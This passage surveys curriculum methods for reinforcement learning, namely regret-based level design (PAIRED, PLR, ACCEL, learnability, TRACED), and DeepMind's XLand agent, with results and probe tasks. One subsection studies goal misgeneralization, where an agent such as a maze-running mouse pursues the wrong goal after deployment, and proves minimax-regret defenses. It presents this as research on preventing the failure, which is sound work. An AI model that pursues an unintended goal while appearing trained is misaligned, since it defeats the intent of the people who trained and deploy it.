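where the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Regret is thus the return that the agent misses and a better policy would have earned.

A designer that maximizes regret has to find levels that the agent fails but another policy could solve. Walling off the goal of a maze doesn't raise regret, because the best policy then also earns nothing and regret is zero. A simpler rule, choosing the levels where the agent earns least, would let the designer build these unsolvable mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

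Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, regardless of how long it takes. Its expected return on a level is then its success rate p. The table compares four levels, and its last column shows a newer score called learnability, p(1 − p).

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return (p) | Regret | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
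| Solved one time in ten | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solved half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always solved | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A designer that minimizes the agent's return picks the impossible level. One that maximizes regret picks the level solved one time in ten, and one that maximizes learnability picks the level solved half the time. Domain randomization picks all four levels equally often, so the agent spends half its training on levels from which it can learn nothing.

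Training by regret is a game in which the designer tries to raise the agent's regret and the agent tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent then has a minimax regret policy, meaning that its largest regret on any level is as small as possible. They also prove that if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, a minimax regret policy does too, as long as the gap between success and failure rewards is larger than the spread of rewards within either group. Domain randomization and designers that minimize the agent's return do not have this guarantee. These results hold only at equilibrium, which networks trained against each other may never reach. A minimax regret policy also may not have the highest average score.

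### PAIRED: a generator and two agents

The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so a designer can only estimate regret. PAIRED, a method by Dennis and colleagues, uses a second agent to make this estimate.

In each round, a generator network builds a maze by placing the agent's starting point, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. The agent that the researchers want to train, called the protagonist, plays the maze several times, and so does a second agent, the antagonist. The estimate is

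regret ≈ best return of the antagonist − average return of the protagonist.

The generator and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three then update their weights. If the maze is impossible, neither agent earns anything, so the generator's reward is zero.

The method also tends to raise the difficulty gradually if faster solutions receive higher rewards. Suppose the reward for success is 1 minus 0.01 per step, and the protagonist fails in two mazes that the antagonist solves in 10 and 50 steps. The estimated regrets are 0.9 and 0.5, so the generator gets a higher reward for proposing the easier maze. Once the protagonist can solve mazes like that, the generator has to build harder ones.

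Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on hand-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs. The agents saw only a small area around them and had recurrent memory. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimizing generator and 0% for agents trained with domain randomization. In a harder one, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. The team also trained a simulated hopping robot while a generator applied forces to its joints. When the team lifted the limits on those forces, the return-minimizing generator made the task impossible and the robot's reward fell to zero, whereas the PAIRED generator kept the task feasible.

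PAIRED's estimate of regret depends on the antagonist's skill. A maze that defeats both agents has an estimated regret of zero, even if a better agent could solve it. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) improved the method, partly by rewarding the generator and both agents for unpredictable choices. The improved version performed about as well as methods that don't train a generator.

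### Replaying and editing levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) in 2021, and AdA was later trained with a modified version. In some rounds, the agent plays new random levels. The algorithm scores each level by the agent's estimated regret and stores the high-scoring ones in a buffer. In other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the buffer, and the algorithm updates their scores. It favors levels with high scores and those the agent has not played for a while, since old scores may be out of date.

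In the original version, the agent learns from both new random levels and replayed ones. In the robust version, it learns only from replayed levels, and plays new ones just so that the algorithm can score them. The robust version is closer to the game in the equilibrium theorem, where the designer chooses every training level, but it requires about twice as much play for the same number of network updates.

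The two most common estimates of regret rely on the agent's own value estimate V, its prediction of the return still to come. Positive value loss averages the advantage A over the T steps of an episode, counting negative values as zero:

PVL = (1/T) Σ max(Aₜ, 0)

A is calculated from the agent's prediction errors at that step and later ones, so the score is high when play went better than the agent expected. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) instead compares V with the highest return the agent has ever obtained on the level:

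MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − Vₜ)

ACCEL, published in 2022, also makes small random edits to levels. After the agent has trained on some high-scoring levels from the buffer, the algorithm edits them, for instance by adding or moving a few walls. It then scores the edited levels and stores those with high estimated regret. Over many edits, this can produce complex levels that random sampling would almost never generate.

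In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) re-ran these methods as baselines for their own method. The table shows average success rates on 12 unfamiliar mazes and on six unfamiliar terrains for a simulated two-legged walker. On the terrains, an episode counts as a success if its return exceeds 230 out of a maximum of 300. The team ran fewer copies of each game in parallel than ACCEL's developers had, so the scores may differ from those first published.

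| Method | Mazes, 10,000 updates | Mazes, 20,000 updates | Walker, 10,000 updates | Walker, 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 23% | 41% | 6% | 3% |
| Robust PLR | 45% | 65% | 7% | 6% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% | 29% | 34% |

Comparing methods at equal numbers of updates favors the replay methods, because their updates take longer. In the mazes, 20,000 updates with domain randomization took 12.4 hours, about as long as 10,000 with ACCEL (12.9 hours) or robust PLR (14.9 hours). At these roughly equal times, the success rates were 41% for domain randomization, 45% for robust PLR and 54% for ACCEL. The walker results are clearer, because doubling the training did not help domain randomization and ACCEL stayed far ahead.

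Domain randomization also did much better in these mazes than it had in 2020. After 20,000 updates, it solved a maze called Labyrinth in 58% of trials, whereas Dennis and colleagues had reported no successes in a maze of that name. The training differed in several ways, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the early results understated the baseline's performance.

### What the estimates measure

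Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether the usual estimates track regret. They built JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot navigates to a goal using laser distance readings. For an agent trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over its range of success rates. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and it rose slightly with the success rate p, whereas regret on solvable levels with a reward of 0 or 1 is 1 − p, which falls as p rises. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had mastered often scored highly.

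As a result, the buffers contained mostly easy levels. Averaged over training, agents succeeded on 84% of the levels in PLR's buffer when it used MaxMC scores, and on 97% of those in ACCEL's. Average learnability was 0.02 for PLR and 0.01 for ACCEL, out of a possible 0.25.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value estimates cause the problem, and the four levels from the earlier table show how that could happen. Suppose V stays constant during an episode. If V equaled p on each level, MaxMC would equal the true regret once the agent had solved every solvable level at least once. But a robot that senses only its surroundings may be unable to tell the levels apart, and V would then be the average success rate, 0.4. MaxMC would depend only on whether the agent had ever solved the level. It would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if the agent had, even on the level it had mastered, and 0 − 0.4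 = −0.4 if it had not. After ten attempts at the level with p = 0.1, there is still a 35% chance that the agent has never solved it.

Their alternative, sampling for learnability, measures the agent's success rate directly. At regular intervals the agent plays thousands of random levels without learning from them. The algorithm scores each level's learnability as p(1 − p), where p, the success rate, is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement. It then trains the agent on the highest-scoring levels, in some cases mixed with random ones. Levels chosen this way had an average success rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22.

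To compare the methods, the team drew 10,000 random solvable levels and found the ones on which each agent did worst. Each agent then replayed its worst levels, so that bad luck in the first round would not affect its score. Sampling for learnability gave the best results on these levels in JaxNav and in a standard maze environment. But averaged over all the levels, every method, including domain randomization, did about equally well in single-robot JaxNav. With several robots, PLR and ACCEL did not beat domain randomization.

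The tuning may have helped the baseline, domain randomization. The researchers tuned PPO, the underlying learning algorithm, for domain randomization and reused those settings for every other method, although they also searched widely for good settings specific to PLR and ACCEL. It is therefore unclear how well the replay methods would do with PPO tuned for them. The results do show that an untuned baseline can make a curriculum look better than it is.

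The study's results suggest that the weak point was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. In single-robot JaxNav, an agent trained on levels ranked by 1 − p, with impossible levels removed in advance, matched sampling for learnability. Removing those levels made the score close to true regret. When they were left in, the same score did badly because it favored them. Replacing PLR's usual score with learnability also improved PLR.

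Learnability applies only where an attempt either succeeds or fails, and the extra play it requires is practical mainly in fast simulators. It also depends on random sampling to find useful levels.

### Better estimates, varied instructions and small budgets

Cho and colleagues kept regret as the aim but tried to estimate it better. Regret on a level depends partly on how well the agent understands what its actions will do there, but positive value loss doesn't account for this. Their method, TRACED, trains an additional network to predict the next observation and adds that network's average error to positive value loss. It also favors a level if the estimated difficulty of other levels falls after the agent trains on it, on the theory that what the agent learns there transfers. TRACED otherwise follows ACCEL.

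After 10,000 updates, TRACED solved 66% of the maze trials and 36% of the walker trials, compared with ACCEL's 54% and 29%. In multi-robot JaxNav, it did about as well as sampling for learnability, in a test with three training runs and a fifth of the original training time. It is less certain how much each of TRACED's two additions contributes. The paper reports two maze scores for the method without the prediction error, 40% in one comparison and 60% in another, although the full method scored 70% in both. Differences of that size between small sets of runs make the exact ranking of these methods doubtful.

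TRACED agents also solved 27% of perfect mazes on a 51×51 grid, much larger than the mazes they trained on. Like Procgen's mazes, these have no loops, so an agent can reach any goal by following one wall, without comparing routes.

The methods so far vary the level but keep the goal the same. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies both, with goals given as instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Many combinations are impossible, such as opening a red door in a level without doors. When the researchers drew instructions and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost nothing, while robust PLR and ACCEL gradually filled their buffers with solvable pairs and produced agents that did far better.

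The researchers then restricted each instruction to objects present in the level, which made 83.4% of the pairs solvable. Domain randomization caught up with the replay methods, at about 92% on the hand-designed tests, while robust PLR and ACCEL improved by only 1 to 3%. In this experiment, the advantage of choosing by regret therefore came almost entirely from filtering out impossible tasks. Even a crude estimate such as MaxMC can do this, because it gives low scores to levels on which the agent has never earned any reward.

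ACCEL did well here even when it started with one room, one object and a one-step instruction, and all further complexity came from edits. Leaving out edits to either the instruction or the level reduced performance significantly, and making one edit at a time instead of seven to ten cut it by about 40%.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also mention that an agent may be unable to reduce its regret on some levels, a problem that better estimates would not solve. In the game with two buttons and a hidden number, for example, an agent allowed a single press earns ½ on average, but a policy that happened to suit the number would earn 1. The regret stays at ½, so a designer that maximizes regret could keep choosing such levels long after the agent has learned all it can from them.

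Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, consider the case where a new agent can train on only 50 levels. They use a hierarchy in which a teacher observes how well a student performs on 10 to 15 fixed evaluation levels, then sets the parameters of the student's next training level. The teacher's reward is the student's total improvement on the evaluation levels, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven, and does not involve regret. Because each of the teacher's decisions requires a whole period of student training, they also train a generative model to produce artificial records of students' progress, so that the teacher can learn with less student training.

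Students taught this way outperformed those trained with ACCEL, PAIRED and domain randomization in mazes, a walker and a simulated moon landing. However, the comparison favors the new method, because each student received 1,000 updates, compared with 30,000 in ACCEL's original experiments, and the teacher had already practiced on about 2,500 levels with earlier students. The approach makes most sense when many agents need training and each level takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues expect it to become less efficient when the teacher has many parameters to set.

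### Regret as a defense against wrong goals

Maximizing regret could also find the levels that reveal when an agent has learned the wrong goal, without anyone identifying those levels in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* considers a mouse whose cheese is almost always in one corner of the maze. A mouse that always runs to that corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a designer that maximizes regret will keep putting the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

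The paper proves two theorems about this. They concern distinguishing levels, where a policy can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still fall short of the best true return by more than some amount C. On all other training levels, pursuing the wrong goal perfectly also earns the best true return. The paper scales returns between 0 and 1 and assumes that training ends within a small margin ε of the best possible result.

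The first theorem covers ordinary training on a fixed distribution of levels. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, some policy counts as successfully trained yet pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment. If a share b of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, its average return there is more than bC below the best possible. For example, if distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. If any policy within 0.01 of the optimum counts as successfully trained, this mouse does too, although it may fail on nearly every level after deployment. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, not how likely training is to produce it.

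According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best true return after deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. If the policy's input identifies the level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels. When the agent observes only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

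In experiments with procedurally generated grid worlds, domain randomization produced agents that pursued the wrong goal when levels that distinguished it from the intended goal were rare. Training by regret was more robust but did not always find a minimax regret policy. Some of its agents still pursued the wrong goal, though less often with the more advanced methods.

Such failures do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the designer always finds the levels with the highest regret. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the designer falls short of this. For example, PLR cannot replay a distinguishing level until random sampling has produced one. The theorem also requires that distinguishing levels can be generated before deployment and have correct rewards. Minimizing the agent's return is not a substitute for maximizing regret, because the designer may then concentrate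 on levels where even the best policy earns little.

The estimates discussed above may be another obstacle. If the mouse always runs to the empty corner on a level, its success rate and the level's learnability are both zero, so an algorithm that selects by learnability would discard the level even though its true regret is 1. MaxMC would also score the level low until the mouse happened to run into the cheese. When the paper appeared in 2025, no one had tested how sampling for learnability affects wrong goals.

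## XLand: one agent for many games

Most of the methods in the last section generate only levels. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) also generated the goals and the other players. They built a 3D simulation called XLand and trained a single agent to play whatever game the generator produced, giving it the game's goal as part of its input.

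### Worlds, games and co-players

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and the policies that control the other players. The world is a layout plus the starting position of everything in it. The generator fills a rectangular grid with tiles, such as floors at different heights and ramps between them, so that neighboring tiles fit together. It then places movable cubes, pyramids, spheres and slabs in three colors. Up to three players share the world. Each sees it in first person, can pick up objects and carries one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting point.

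A game consists of one goal per player. Goals are built from simple conditions that are true or false at any moment: two things are within a meter of each other, something is on a floor of a certain color, a player is holding an object, or one thing is in view of another. The team used 212 such conditions, along with their negations. Conditions joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. In the test set, each goal has at most three options, and each option has at most three conditions.

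XLand's physics, controls and observation format never change, so it counts as one environment that can produce a great many tasks.

### From a goal to a reward

If a true condition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is

r = max over options (min over the conditions in that option)

The minimum is 1 only if every condition in the option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. In an example goal from Stooke and colleagues, the player must either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it.

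Suppose the agent stands next to the yellow sphere with empty hands and sees an opponent whose hands are also empty. The first option's conditions are 0 and 1, so its minimum is 0. The second option's conditions are all 1, so its minimum is 1 and the reward is max(0, 1) = 1. If the opponent grabs the yellow sphere, the second option falls to 0, and so does the reward. The agent can restore the reward by picking up a purple sphere, as long as it stays within a meter of the yellow one.

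An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps on which the goal was satisfied. An agent that takes 300 steps to satisfy its goal and then keeps it satisfied scores 600.

The policy receives the agent's own goal as input, but not the reward or the other players' goals. The agent therefore has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded, which limits how it can adapt within an episode. In the game with two buttons and a hidden number, an agent with memory learns the number from its first reward, but an XLand agent would never see that reward. The XLand agent can still remember what it has tried and notice that the scene does not yet match its goal.

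### A large space and a small sample

Stooke and colleagues estimate that worlds of 9×9 tiles have more than 10¹⁶ layouts, not counting the placement of objects. For goals with three options of three conditions each, they calculate that there are more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

Training covered a tiny part of this space. According to DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the final generation of agents played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million distinct tasks, an average of about 65 full episodes per task.

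The size of the space also overstates its variety. Swapping purple and yellow throughout a goal usually counts as creating a new game, though the challenge barely changes. To keep training and test tasks separate, the team therefore had the generator reject any training game that matched a test game, even after recoloring, and any world from the test set. Training and test games still draw on the same 212 conditions, so a test task combines familiar parts in a new way.

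### A network that weighs its options

Training had three layers. In the innermost layer, the reinforcement learning algorithm V-MPO updated the weights of a recurrent network. Each agent ran on eight of Google's TPU chips at about 50,000 steps per second. At that rate, 200 billion steps take 46 days.

The network has a module for goals, which estimates the return the agent could expect from pursuing the whole goal and from pursuing each of its options alone for the rest of the episode. If the estimate for an option is higher than the estimate for the whole goal, the module switches to the internal state for that option. The design relies on the fact that an extra way to earn reward can never lower the best achievable return, so a goal is worth at least as much as any of its options.

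Comparing predicted returns at decision time comes close to internal planning, but the designers built this comparison into the network, so it did not emerge from varied training. It also covers only a handful of options and does not work out the moves that would achieve them. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly warns against reading too much into the agent's grasp of its goals, because the architecture includes a separate copy of the module for each option. The meaning of "or" is therefore built in, and the agent did not have to learn it.

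### Three tests for a training task

The second layer, dynamic task generation, decided what each agent trained on. The generator proposed a task, and the agent played ten episodes of it without learning from them. A control policy that chose actions at random played another ten. The task became part of training only if it passed three tests, where R is a return and the letters m and p stand for adjustable thresholds:

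1. The agent seldom scores high: Pr(R_agent > m₁) < p₁.
2. The agent usually beats random play by some margin: Pr(R_agent > R_random + m₂) > p₂.
3. Random play scores low on average: mean R_random < m₃.

Stooke and colleagues suggest, as an example, m₁ = 450 and p₁ = 0.1, m₂ = 2 and p₂ = 0.9, and m₃ = 5. With ten episodes, these values reject a task if the agent scores above 450 even once, if it fails even once to beat random play by more than 2 points, or if random play averages 5 or more. A goal such as "do not hold the purple sphere" fails the third test because random play satisfies it most of the time. A task with an unreachable object fails the second because neither the agent nor random play earns any points. A task on which the agent earns between 20 and 200 points each time, and random play earns none, passes all three. Once the agent regularly earns 500 on that task, it fails the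 first test and is rejected.

The second test also discards solvable tasks that the agent always fails, even though its regret on them is high. In this respect, the method is closer to sampling for learnability than to selecting by regret.

The team had already used a similar filter to select the worlds. In a separate run, they trained an agent to find a single object, first in one open room and then in altered copies of earlier worlds. A new world stayed in the training set only if the agent succeeded at least once in 100 attempts but in fewer than half of them. As the agent improved, the worlds that passed the filter came to include longer routes, forks and hidden objects. The main experiment drew its worlds from all stages of this process, so they ranged from simple to complex.

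### Populations and generations

Thresholds that help a beginner may later leave an agent with nothing to learn. The team therefore trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and used population-based training to adjust them. The system regularly compared pairs of agents on validation tasks. If one agent was at least as good as the other at several points of the score distribution, and better overall, a copy of it replaced the weaker agent. The copy kept the better agent's weights, but the system randomly raised or lowered some of its thresholds and learning settings, for instance by a factor of 1.2. Thresholds that produced better agents spread through the population.

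The third layer linked five such populations, called generations. Each new generation started with fresh networks. For the first four billion steps, they learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, a technique called distillation. The best agents from earlier generations also joined the pool of co-players, which at first contained only one player that never moved and one that acted at random.

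The first two generations trained with a modified reward called self reward-play. It pays the agent for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on:

modified reward at step t = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Under the modified reward, an agent with the goal "hold a purple sphere" earns a point for picking the sphere up, another for dropping it and a third for picking it up again. This is meant to encourage exploration. An agent that cannot see its reward takes a risk under the ordinary reward whenever it moves things around, because it may already be satisfying its goal. With the modified reward, it can earn points only by changing the situation. But it does not learn to keep its goal satisfied this way, so the last three generations used the ordinary reward.

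From the third generation on, the selected tasks changed markedly as the agents improved. Co-players became stronger, games became more competitive, and goals offered fewer options. The agents also had to change more conditions before they could earn any reward. This progression resulted from the three tests and the adjustment of their thresholds, without anyone programming it.

### How to score very different games

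As in Procgen, reward scales differ between games, so the scores need normalizing. Stooke and colleagues divide the agent's return by an estimate of the best achievable return, which is the return of the best mixture of a set of reference players. They report these normalized scores at each percentile from 0 to 50. For example, the 10th-percentile score is one that the agent matches or exceeds in about 90% of tasks. Participation is the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward.

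An invented example with 11 tasks illustrates the effect. A broad agent has normalized scores of 0, 30, 50, 60, 80, 90, 100, 100, 110, 120 and 130%. A specialist scores 0% on four tasks, 10% on one, 20% on another and 200% on the remaining five.

| Agent | Average | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 79% | 91% | 30% | 90% |
| Specialist | 94% | 64% | 0% | 20% |

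The specialist has the higher average, but the broad agent does better on every other measure. Because the team ignores percentiles above the median, the specialist gets no credit for excelling at fewer than half of the tasks.

Scores can exceed 100% because the reference players are not perfect. For the test set, the team used a fixed group of players that included agents from earlier phases of the project, which had trained on simpler versions of the tasks. A score of 112% means that the agent earned 12% more than the best mixture of these players. The score is not relative to human or optimal play.

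### The final agent

The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by combining each of 1,678 world-game pairs with seven different co-players. The table shows how the best agents performed after the last generation that used self reward-play and after the final generation.

| Measure on test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
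| Median | 79% | 112% |

(A chart in DeepMind's post shows slightly lower final figures, 94% for participation and 110% for the median.)

Participation hardly rose in the last three generations, while the score at the 10th percentile more than tripled. The agents had thus learned to earn some reward in most games by the end of the second generation, and they learned to play the games well in later generations.

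Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks in which the agent never earned any reward and concluded that a human could not have solved them either. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one task a rare physics error had put the object out of reach. The agent earned some reward in every remaining task, but this is a low bar because one rewarding step out of 900 is enough. They also identified the impossible tasks only after the agent had failed them. The 82% at the 10th percentile is better evidence of broad competence, though it is relative to the reference players.

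The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, some of them unlike anything the generator could produce. The agent's average return across all 42 was 585. No policy can exceed 900, so the agent earned at least 65% of what an optimal policy could.

### Thirty minutes of further training

To test fine-tuning, Stooke and colleagues trained the final agent on each of several hand-written tasks for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. They did this without task selection or a population. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch for the same number of steps.

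| Agent | Share of the 900-point upper bound |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% |
| Final agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final agent, fine-tuned | 77% |

In most of these tasks, the networks trained from scratch earned nothing. Fine-tuning improved the agent's return on every task, by 340% on average. In one task, the agent had to lead a player that was following it onto a certain floor. It had never earned a reward on this task before fine-tuning, but did so consistently afterward. The zero-shot score of 39% is well below the 65% for all the hand-written tasks, so the selection evidently leaned toward hard tasks, which left more room for improvement.

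Earlier training on many games clearly gave the network a much better starting point. However, the comparison counts only the last 100 million steps, and the agent had already trained for about 2,000 times as many. That earlier training is worthwhile only if it can be reused for many new tasks. The comparison also did not include a longer run from scratch, which might have solved some of the tasks.

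### Training without task selection

Stooke and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. In the early phase, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell significantly as the team removed dynamic task generation and then the two components of self reward-play. Without any of them, the agent learned no meaningful policy, although the generator still produced an enormous variety of tasks.

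The experiments on the later phase trained agents for 20 billion steps in a setup like that of the third generation, and compared scores at the 10th percentile. Replacing population-based training with a fixed range of settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal module with a simpler network lowered it by roughly another 30%. The largest loss, about 65%, came from removing only dynamic task generation. These percentages are approximate because the published curves show the spread within a population, not across repeated runs, but a 65% loss is too large to attribute easily to chance.

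Variety without task selection was therefore not enough in XLand, whereas random sampling from a large set of levels worked well in Procgen. A likely reason is that XLand's random tasks offer less of an implicit curriculum. Some may reward almost any behavior, while others may give no reward until the agent has found an object, carried it up a ramp and kept an opponent away from it. The version without dynamic task generation presumably still used worlds selected by the earlier filter, so training on entirely unfiltered tasks might have given even worse results.

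It is less clear which kind of selection helped. The ablation removed all three tests at once, so it cannot separate the benefit of discarding hopeless or trivial tasks from the benefit of adjusting difficulty to the agent. Filtering alone may account for most of the gain, as it did for Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. Unlike the CoinRun team, which compared training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, the XLand team did not vary the number of games or worlds while holding the rest of the training constant. Its results therefore cannot show whether 70,000 games would have done as well as 700,000.

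Outsiders cannot run these missing experiments in the original system. Brennan, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning* that neither XLand nor its successor XLand 2.0, where AdA was trained, is open-source, so other researchers cannot build on the work or validate its results. They offer a 3D substitute called OpenXLand. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) had already released a much faster version of the idea, on a 2D grid, in *XLand-MiniGrid*.

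## What probe tasks showed about the XLand agent

The XLand agent's scores measure how well it played but not how it chose its actions. To learn more about its choices, Stooke and colleagues gave the final agent probe tasks, which they built by hand to test particular abilities and kept out of training. Some took place in worlds that the generator could not produce. The team also changed the agent's goal partway through an episode and examined the network's internal activity.

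### Switching between options

The team described three successful episodes in detail. In one, the agent could earn its reward in any of three ways, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. The sphere was out of sight behind the agent, so the agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the orange floor. About 2.5 seconds into the episode, it saw the sphere. The network's estimate of the sphere option's value jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

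The network compared the predicted returns of two courses of action and chose the better one, which looks like planning, but its designers had built this comparison into its module for goals, called the goal-attention module. During training, a penalty pushed the estimated return for the whole goal toward the highest of the estimates for the goal and its separate options. The network still had to learn these estimates, and it did so imperfectly. On goals with several options, its estimate for the whole goal matched or exceeded every option's estimate about 90% of the time.

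The network could have produced an estimate like this without working out a route, because billions of training steps could have taught it that holding a pyramid with a sphere in view usually leads to a high return. A better test of planning would put the sphere in view but make it reachable only by a long detour, then check whether the estimate still jumped.

### An improvised ramp

In another episode, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor that had no ramp leading up to it. The generator never produced such worlds. The agent circled the raised block and began throwing objects around. About five seconds in, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place with its gadget, which made it a ramp. When the agent faced the ramp a moment later, with the pyramid beyond it, its value estimate rose sharply, and it walked up.

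The agent may have planned the throw, predicting that a slab in that position would work as a ramp, or it may have relied on heuristics, throwing things for lack of a better idea and then recognizing something that looked like a ramp. Stooke and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and suggest that the agent may have been searching for a hidden ramp or may have had a habit of moving objects around when stuck. The timing slightly favors the heuristic account, because the agent's estimate of success rose only once the ramp was in view, and a planner might have expected success earlier. Freezing the slab at the right moment is harder to explain as luck, although holding a useful object still may well have helped in many training games.

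DeepMind also published clips of the agent reaching the pyramid in several ways in the same task. This variety might reflect flexible planning, but an agent that exploits whichever helpful accident happens first would also vary its solutions.

### Three cubes in a room

The third episode took place in a large open room with a black, a purple and a yellow cube. The agent had to get the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is to line up the cubes with purple in the middle. Few of the possible cube positions meet all three conditions, so the puzzle is much harder in the simulation than as a logic problem, where the conditions have only eight combinations of true and false.

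The agent first pushed the cubes together. At about ten seconds it looked at the result, in which yellow and black were too close, and moved the cubes again. It kept rearranging them and looking at the result until about 50 seconds in, when it happened on an arrangement that worked and stopped.

The agent's forty seconds of reshuffling fit trial and error much better than planning. An agent that could plan the arrangement would have built the line directly, perhaps with a few corrections for clumsy handling. Stooke and colleagues call this behavior experimentation and suggest that it may be a general fallback for when the agent does not know what to do. The agent left the cubes alone once they were arranged, even though its value estimate stayed fairly low.

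DeepMind's announcement is similarly cautious in interpreting the agent's behavior, describing "general, heuristic behaviours" that suit many tasks rather than solutions optimized for particular ones. DeepMind adds that the agent's intention is hard to determine because much of its behavior looks accidental but recurs consistently.

### Other hand-written games

The agent earned some reward in 36 of the 42 hand-written tasks. Four of these successes are examples of behavior that easily fits both accounts.

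| Task | What the agent did | As planning | As a heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a sphere from reaching the bottom of a slope, without holding it | Threw it uphill and blocked it with its body | Predicts where the sphere will roll | Stands in the way of things that roll |
| Keep a hiding player in view | Followed the player closely | Predicts that the player will slip away | Stays near whatever it needs to see |
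| Hold a sphere whose color the opponent's sphere does not beat | Stole the opponent's yellow sphere | Predicts that a black sphere would earn nothing | Takes the sphere that is causing trouble |
| Reach one of two cubes after losing sight of both | Reached the correct one | Remembers the cube's place and picks a route | Turns toward the right color at the start and keeps going |

In the third task, neither this agent nor the best one from the previous generation deliberately went for the purple sphere. The opponent wanted only the yellow one, so the agent could have earned the reward with purple without competition. An agent that compared all three spheres should have noticed this.

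### Traps, second ramps and followers

Some probe tasks placed the target object across a chasm that the agent could not get out of once it fell in. The agent was supposed to bridge the chasm with objects, but it fell in instead. Every training world had allowed it to return from wherever it went, so jumping down had never done worse than waste time. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. A planner that made this assumption would fall in, and so would an agent that simply heads for its target. The failure is therefore clearer evidence of something missing from the training worlds than of an absence of planning. It also shows that experimentation works only if the agent can undo its mistakes. Training tasks for the successor agent, AdA, did involve irreversible actions, according to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

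The agent also failed whenever it had to build several ramps to climb several floors. Luck would explain this if the agent also built single ramps by luck, because several ramps take several lucky throws and the gadget holds an object for only five seconds. However, an agent that planned only a short way ahead would also fail.

In the Find Cube With Teaser task, the agent can see the cube but cannot go straight to it. The agent never reached the cube. In a similar world where the target was a floor, it succeeded at least once. These two results are weak evidence about its ability to find detours.

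Three tasks required the agent to influence another player, and it received no reward in any of them. In one, the other player wanted to be near the agent, and the agent had to get that player onto a certain floor. Walking there and waiting would probably have been enough, but the agent could not see the other player's goal, so it would have had to test how that player reacted to discover that it would follow. The agent experimented with objects but not with players. Stooke and colleagues attribute this to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want or believe.

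A simpler explanation is that the agent probably had almost no practice with goals of this kind, because they are usually impossible in XLand and the filter discarded tasks on which the agent never scored. After half an hour of fine-tuning, it succeeded consistently in the easier version, which a fixed habit of going to the floor would explain.

### Matches between snapshots

The evidence on social behavior comes from many more episodes. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 snapshots of the agent during its last generation of training and had every snapshot play every other, and itself, in 1,000 worlds per pairing. In hide and seek, later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking, though the agent had never trained against any of these opponents.

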